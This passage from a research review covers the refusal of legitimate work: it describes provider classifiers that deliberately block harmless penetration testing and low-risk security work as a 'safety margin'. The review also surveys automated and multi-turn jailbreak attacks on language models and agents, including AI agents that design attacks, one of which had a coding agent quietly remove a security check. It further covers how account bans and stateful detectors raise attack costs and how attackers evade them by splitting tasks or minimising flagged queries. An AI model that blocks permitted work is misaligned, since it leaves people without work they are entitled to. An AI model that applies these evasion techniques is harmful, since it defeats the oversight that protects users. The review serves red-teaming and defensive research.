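The ranking almost reversed. Chain of Attack fell from first to joint third, mainly because it had relied on a large budget and a lenient judge. Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation towards its goal, did almost as well with the smaller budget on all four models tested. Multi-turn attacks therefore succeed more often partly because they make more attempts, but how much this matters varies greatly between attacks.

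The two attacks that did best under the strict conditions both write each prompt using the target's last reply. This suggests that feedback is useful within a conversation, although Bayoumi and colleagues found little benefit from it when their attacker had ten attempts. Crescendo's success rate fell substantially when Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced its prompt writer with those of other attacks. Changing how Crescendo revised failed prompts or when it restarted usually had less effect. The prompt writers differ in more than their use of feedback, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

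They also tested whether an attacker needs a variety of strategies. XTeaming prepares a new strategy for each run, while Crescendo repeats the same one and relies on randomness to vary the conversation. When the rest of the attack was held equal, Crescendo got most of its successes within a few runs and XTeaming improved more slowly, but both reached about the same level of success.

Other comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks disagree. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a trained attacker model's success rate peaked at 73% with a single message and 77% with up to three, although the single message could be longer. *MultiBreak* (2026) finds that conversations expose more weaknesses than single prompts when each gets one attempt, so neither benefits from retries. But the paper sorts its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so it may have compared conversations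 already known to work with single prompts not known to work.

Retrying can't always replace a conversation, though. An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts needs several replies, because no single reply contains the harmful result.

### What people change between attempts

The evidence suggests six things that human attackers vary:

- **Wording.** Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest kept shortening prompts that already worked.
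- **Strategy.** Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in their contest, with an average of four per attempt. The most successful ones differed between agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer.
- **Conversation length.** Li and colleagues' testers could use as many messages as they liked, and usually used several.
- **Division of the task.** Attackers ask for a harmful result in parts.
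- **Target model.** Contest participants moved freely between models, and a real attacker can choose the most permissive one that is good enough.
- **Use of other people's work.** Attackers copy public jailbreaks and adapt them.

Automated methods cover the first two much better than the rest:

| Method | Wording | Strategy | Conversation length | Division of the task | Target model | Others' attacks |
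|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | Fixed | Fixed | One message | No | Fixed | Yes |
| Best-of-*N* sampling | Varies at random | Fixed | One message | No | Fixed | No |
| GCG, AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter | Varies | Fixed | One message | No | Can transfer | AmpleGCG learns from GCG's |
| PAIR, TAP | Varies | Varies a little | One message | No | Fixed | No |
| Bandit attack | Fixed | Chosen from a list | One message | No | Can practise on another | Yes |
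| IHO | Varies | Shifts with training | One message | No | Can practise on another | No |
| Crescendo, XTeaming | Varies | Varies in XTeaming | Several messages | Within one conversation | Fixed | No |

Some of these omissions are deliberate. A developer testing how robust one model is has no reason to let the attacker switch to another. But such a test doesn't measure whether a real attacker would get what they want. Tests that use a fixed list of behaviours have the same limitation, because a real attacker can often reach the same end through a different request.

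A more serious gap is that the automated methods don't divide a harmful task into smaller requests. A judge that scores one reply against one harmful request will miss harm spread over several innocent-looking requests, so more attempts won't reveal it. Multi-turn attacks cover part of this gap, but only within a single conversation.

Strategy also matters more for agents than it did for chatbots. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) tested six attack tools on combinations of models and agent software, and no tool worked on every combination. Suffixes from GCG and AmpleGCG often did worse than the plain request, apparently because they looked more suspicious to the agent than the request itself. A tester who ran only one of these tools could mistake its failure for robustness in the agent. The paper's method, which chooses among the tools, did at least as well as the best single tool in every setting.

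### Is a simple model of the attacker enough?

Most people who misuse a model probably don't run an evolutionary search, so one could argue that tests with public jailbreaks and a few retries are realistic enough. Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar point in older security research, summing up the gap between academic attacks and practice as "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses the same point to argue that expensive defences against such attacks are poor value for systems that detect network intrusions.

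The argument is reasonable for intrusion detectors but applies only partly to language models. Outsiders normally can't query an intrusion detector, whereas anyone can send prompts to a chatbot and read the replies. The argument also counts against GCG more than against PAIR or best-of-*N* sampling, which need no gradients. The absence of known cases is weak evidence, because a victim may never learn how an attacker found a working input.

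Shukla and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker but reach a more worrying conclusion. They designed their bandit attack for an "average Jane", a non-expert who invents nothing, and it still succeeded on most requests. They also found that requests phrased with expert knowledge had an 11% higher success rate on average, even without a jailbreak, and that a language model could rewrite simple requests this way. So lack of expertise may limit an attacker less than it used to.

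A lack of subject knowledge probably limits human attackers in technical fields. Li and colleagues also had their testers try to recover biology knowledge that a model's developers had tried to remove. The testers had no training in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and let them choose their questions. The testers still did better than the automated attacks, but less well than on HarmBench.

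The contests support a compromise between the two views. Most people are poor attackers, but they can copy a working method that someone else has published. In the prompt-injection contest, four people each wrote one of the four most widely applicable groups of attacks, and anybody could have copied them. A safety test should therefore assume an unskilled person with access to the best attack in circulation. Old public prompts are a fair test of this today, but they become a worse one whenever someone posts a better attack.

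It is also wrong to assume a simple attacker when the likely attacker is a government. The espionage group had the resources to attack dozens of organisations and presumably to develop its own jailbreaks.

### Can AI agents replace expert attackers?

The automated methods in the table follow a loop that a person designed. AI agents can now write and run code for long periods, so researchers have begun to let them design the attack.

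Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a system called AHA that works more like a researcher than like PAIR. It runs on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and attacks other AI agents without access to their internals:

1. It picks a test case and states a hypothesis about a weakness, including what evidence would refute it.
2. It designs an attack based on the hypothesis and runs it.
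3. It examines what the target did and decides whether the hypothesis was right.
4. It keeps an explanation for reuse after at least three confirmations, if most of the tests support it.
5. Every ten rounds, a separate agent reviews the findings and looks for gaps or false successes.

AHA can use a series of failures to develop a different kind of attack, which the learning methods described earlier can't do. It can also divide a task into parts. In one case, it had a coding agent make six routine edits that together removed a security check.

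Mao and colleagues tested AHA on three benchmarks, using two coding agents that each ran on three different models. After the learning phase, every method got one attack per new test case, with no feedback. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 76% | 23% | 42% | 47% |
| AutoRISE, the best earlier method | 54% | 6% | 38% | 33% |
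| The benchmarks' own published attacks | 60% | 8% | 43% | 37% |

AHA clearly beat the other automated methods and used fewer queries to learn. Some of its lead may come from a better attacker model, since the other methods used Qwen-3.7-Max during the learning phase. Those methods are also a weak baseline. Replaying the attacks that came with the benchmarks (last row) worked better on average than any of them, and matched AHA on DTap.

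Without the review step, AHA's success rate during learning fell only from 74% to 72%, but its success rate on new cases fell by 18 percentage points. An attack's success rate while it is searching is therefore a poor guide to whether what it learned will work on new cases.

*Claudini* (2026) uses an agent to invent search algorithms of the GCG type rather than to write prompts. The agent starts with a library of more than 30 published methods, then tests its own algorithms and improves on the results. Against an OpenAI safety classifier, the best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of new requests about weapons of mass destruction, and the agent's best succeeded on 80%. Another of the agent's algorithms, developed on unrelated models, forced a chosen output from the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign in every test case, compared with 82% of cases for the best earlier method after automatic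 tuning.

These large improvements come from white-box attacks, so an outsider couldn't use them directly on a commercial model. Most of the progress also came from recombining and tuning ideas that people had published. Without the library, the same agent's best result was far worse, even though it could search the internet. AHA also had some human help, since Mao and colleagues gave all the methods examples from Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest for the attacks through planted text. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search had found. So far, agents seem better at developing known attacks than at inventing new kinds. The Claudini team suspects that this reflects their setup, in which the agent had to run a full attack to test each idea, rather than a fixed limit on what agents can do.

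Both systems were compared with other programs, so their results don't settle whether agents match expert humans. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 70 black-box challenges on which the best models solved up to 61% and worked over 5,000 times more efficiently than people on difficult ones. That shows a large advantage in speed, but not that the models could solve what an expert could. Nasr and colleagues' 29 scenarios are still the most direct comparison, and the automated search in that study relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. One run of that search did about as well as a strong individual, so a current agent with several runs per scenario might well do better. A contest between such agents and people, with the same targets and query limit, could test this.

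## How do detection and account bans change the cost of an attack?

Comparing attacks by their number of queries assumes that every query costs the same, which is true when the target runs on the attacker's own computer. But a company that serves a model over the internet can monitor its users, and it may ban an account for sending a prompt that looks like an attack. An attack with few queries can then cost more than one with many, if more of its queries are detected.

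### Flagged and unflagged queries

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, made this argument about image filters, such as those that keep nudity off social media. The attacker alters a forbidden image slightly, over and over, and learns only whether the filter accepts each version. A query counts as flagged if the filter rejects it. The attacker's cost is then

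$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one, such as a suspended account.

Debenedetti and colleagues first ran five existing attacks on a standard image classifier, treating one class as forbidden content. The classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the attacks' queries. Among attacks with the same goal, those that sent fewer queries also had fewer flagged, so total queries were still enough to rank them correctly.

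The ranking changed once the researchers redesigned the attacks to get fewer queries flagged, even if that meant making more queries overall. Against a commercial nudity detector, the original version of an attack called RayS needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. On a platform that closed an account after seven flags, the original would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned version about 12.

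These account numbers are hypothetical. The detector is a paid service meant to receive such images, and it doesn't penalize customers for sending them. The threshold of seven comes from Meta's published rules, under which a seventh violation led to a one-day posting restriction, not the loss of the account.

Reducing flagged queries is not always worthwhile. Some of the redesigned attacks had 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but sent at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. That lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs the attacker roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that the real ratio was between 1,000 and 10,000. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) develops attacks that minimise the total cost for a given ratio, with improvements of up to 40% in some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*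 (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. If so, a flagged query has no fixed cost, because after enough of them the defender steps in and the attack ends.

### Adding the price of lost accounts

The same idea gives a rough estimate for language models. Suppose that an attack sends *Q* queries at a price of *q* each, that the provider flags *F* of them, and that it closes an account after *k* flags. If a replacement account costs *a*, counting time and trouble as well as money, the attack costs about

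$$C = qQ + a\,\frac{F}{k}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a query costs one cent, an account costs $20 and the provider closes an account after ten flags:

| Invented example | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 400 | 5,000 |
| Flagged queries | 300 | 50 |
| Price of the queries | $4 | $50 |
| Accounts lost | 30 | 5 |
| Price of the accounts | $600 | $100 |
| Total | $604 | $150 |

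Attack A uses less than a twelfth as many queries as the other attack, but it costs four times as much once bans are included. It becomes the more expensive attack when an account costs more than $1.84.

When a provider flags queries, a query count understates the cost of an attack. It may also rank jailbreak attacks wrongly, because the provider is unlikely to flag the same share of each attack's queries. Filters recognise some kinds of jailbreak much more easily than others, as Chu and colleagues found with prompts built on human templates.

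In the formula, *F* must also refer to flags, not refusals. A model may decline a request without anything counting against the user, and a provider that reviews its logs may flag a harmful reply days after the model gave it. A successful jailbreak can therefore still get the attacker's account banned, whereas an image that gets past a filter has by definition escaped detection.

### Detecting the search itself

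A filter can flag a query only if that query looks bad by itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the search instead. Black-box attacks on image classifiers send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. Their detector keeps a history for each account:

1. Store the user's recent images in a compressed form that places similar-looking images close together.
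2. For each new image, find the 50 most similar ones in the history and average their distances from it.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, treat the image as part of an attack and cancel the account.

The attacker needs a new account after each detection, so the researchers measured cost by the number of detections before the attack succeeded. One existing method, the boundary attack, always succeeded, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered the detector 288 times. Another attack took 325,200 queries and triggered it 6,377 times. Both were detected about once every 51 queries. This is the detector's maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison and starts over after each detection.

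Chen and colleagues then designed attacks to evade their detector. One succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 detections in 13,400 queries. It sent nearly as many queries as the boundary attack but would have lost only a third as many accounts. The researchers also estimated the time and money this attack would require if the attacker avoided every detection and kept a single account. Depending on how the provider stored the query history, producing one altered image would either take over a year or cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without the detector.

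False alarms limit how strict such a detector can be. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order, and they acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. If false alarms are independent and a single one closes an account, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 images has a 63% chance of being banned.

Another weakness is that the detector watches each account separately. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that this detector catches only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore also considers cases where the defender sees only part of an attack.

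These experiments used images, and similar queries are probably a weaker sign of an attack on a language model. Many legitimate programs put each customer's text into the same template, so their prompts look alike too. Monitoring also can't detect preparation that happens elsewhere, such as IHO's training on a downloaded model.

### Trials against guarded commercial models

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers filter prompts and replies, and Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on all eight. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying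 over seven days, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four participants got through all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and one of the four found a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700 hours include time spent by everyone who failed, so they don't measure how long a single attacker would need. The average participant spent about 11 hours and had nearly 900 interactions with the system.

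*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier contest, however, nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts on a prototype, despite prizes of up to $15,000. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. But the prototype refused many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to beat.

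The public trial was easier than a real attack, partly because participants faced few of the consequences of getting caught. Anthropic notes that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers, but it left the classifiers unchanged during the trial. Participants also had an automated grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions.

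In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had found a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took months to develop. Finding the jailbreak cost about $330 but took 660,000 queries, sent from accounts exempt from bans.

Limbach and colleagues report in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments with IHO on commercial models, even though they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They left out Anthropic's models "for similar reasons" and attacked GLM-5.3-Flash instead. That model's filter blocked some requests, but they finished the experiment.

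The suspension shows that a provider can notice and stop a real automated attack. But this single case doesn't establish how many queries an attacker can send before losing an account, or whether they could have continued with a second one.

### What providers do about suspicious users

Providers now act on patterns of use as well as on single prompts. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, describes safeguards that monitor for signs of suspicious activity. If the signs reach certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity.

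Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's product. OpenAI asks these companies to attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that it can trace a flagged request to one person. In its instructions for GPT-5, OpenAI says that it blocks an identifier completely after a violation it is highly confident about, and that it can't currently unblock one. After repeated violations, the whole company can lose access. A company with a few malicious customers therefore has a strong reason to police them, but its other customers could lose the service too.

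Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls and offline monitoring for Claude Fable 5, its 2026 model. The company deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to reduce the risk of letting a harmful one through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate testers. They also block a large fraction of low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.

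On average, filters can still inconvenience ordinary users very little. When Anthropic tested an improved version of Constitutional Classifiers on 5,000 conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But false alarms matter more when they count towards a ban. If each extra refusal counted as a flag and ten flags closed an account, a legitimate user would lose their account after about 2,600 conversations on average. A chemist or a security engineer would probably lose theirs much sooner, because more of their work resembles what the filters are designed to detect.

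OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a safety notice doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation. Users can report a mistaken block, but OpenAI says feedback on a reply doesn't immediately remove checks on the account. Biology researchers at approved organisations may be able to apply for special access. Security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through an Anthropic programme.

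Bans also affect which results researchers can publish. If independent researchers can finish their experiments only on models whose providers tolerate this testing, the literature will contain more successful attacks on those models, even if other models are just as easy to break.

### How much would bans slow an attacker?

The cost reported by UK AISI works out at one twentieth of a cent per query, which includes nothing for lost accounts. Suppose an attacker without an exemption faced the invented figures used earlier, $20 per account and ten flags before a ban. If the provider flagged 1% of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would lose 660 accounts, worth $13,200. At 50%, the attacker would lose 33,000 accounts, worth $660,000. Few people could open that many accounts even if they had the money, and a provider would probably notice them trying.

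Monitoring probably makes heavy search impractical for most attackers. UK AISI expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned, and it recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. The same argument applies to best-of-*N* sampling, which used up to 10,000 attempts per request.

But the true cost could be anywhere in this range or outside it, because the estimate depends on three numbers that outsiders would have to guess: the share of queries that the provider flags, the number of flags it allows before banning an account, and the price of a new account. Tests on exempt accounts can't measure the last two. Tests on local models, which make up most of the evidence on automated attacks, can't measure any of them because no provider monitors the queries.

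Monitoring also hinders finding a jailbreak much more than using one. An attacker who loses 100 accounts while searching may end up with a prompt that works on the first try for anyone who copies it. Until the provider notices and fixes the weakness, those people can use the prompt with almost no effort or expense. A government could probably afford the search even with monitoring in place.

Testers could measure the effect of bans without being banned themselves. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests splitting the test in two. In the main test, the provider tells the testers whenever it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the provider's identity checks, and that time determines the penalty. Real bans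 would leave the testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker works for 20 hours and triggers six bans, and that replacing an account takes five hours. The estimated effort is then 50 hours. Clymer and colleagues measure effort in time so that a developer can compare it with how long a would-be attacker is likely to persist. They would rely partly on expert judgement to estimate the effort of getting accounts in ways that a test team can't legally try. Researchers with exempt accounts could support a similar estimate by reporting how many of their queries the provider flagged, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend. Readers could then apply their own estimate of the effort each flag would add.
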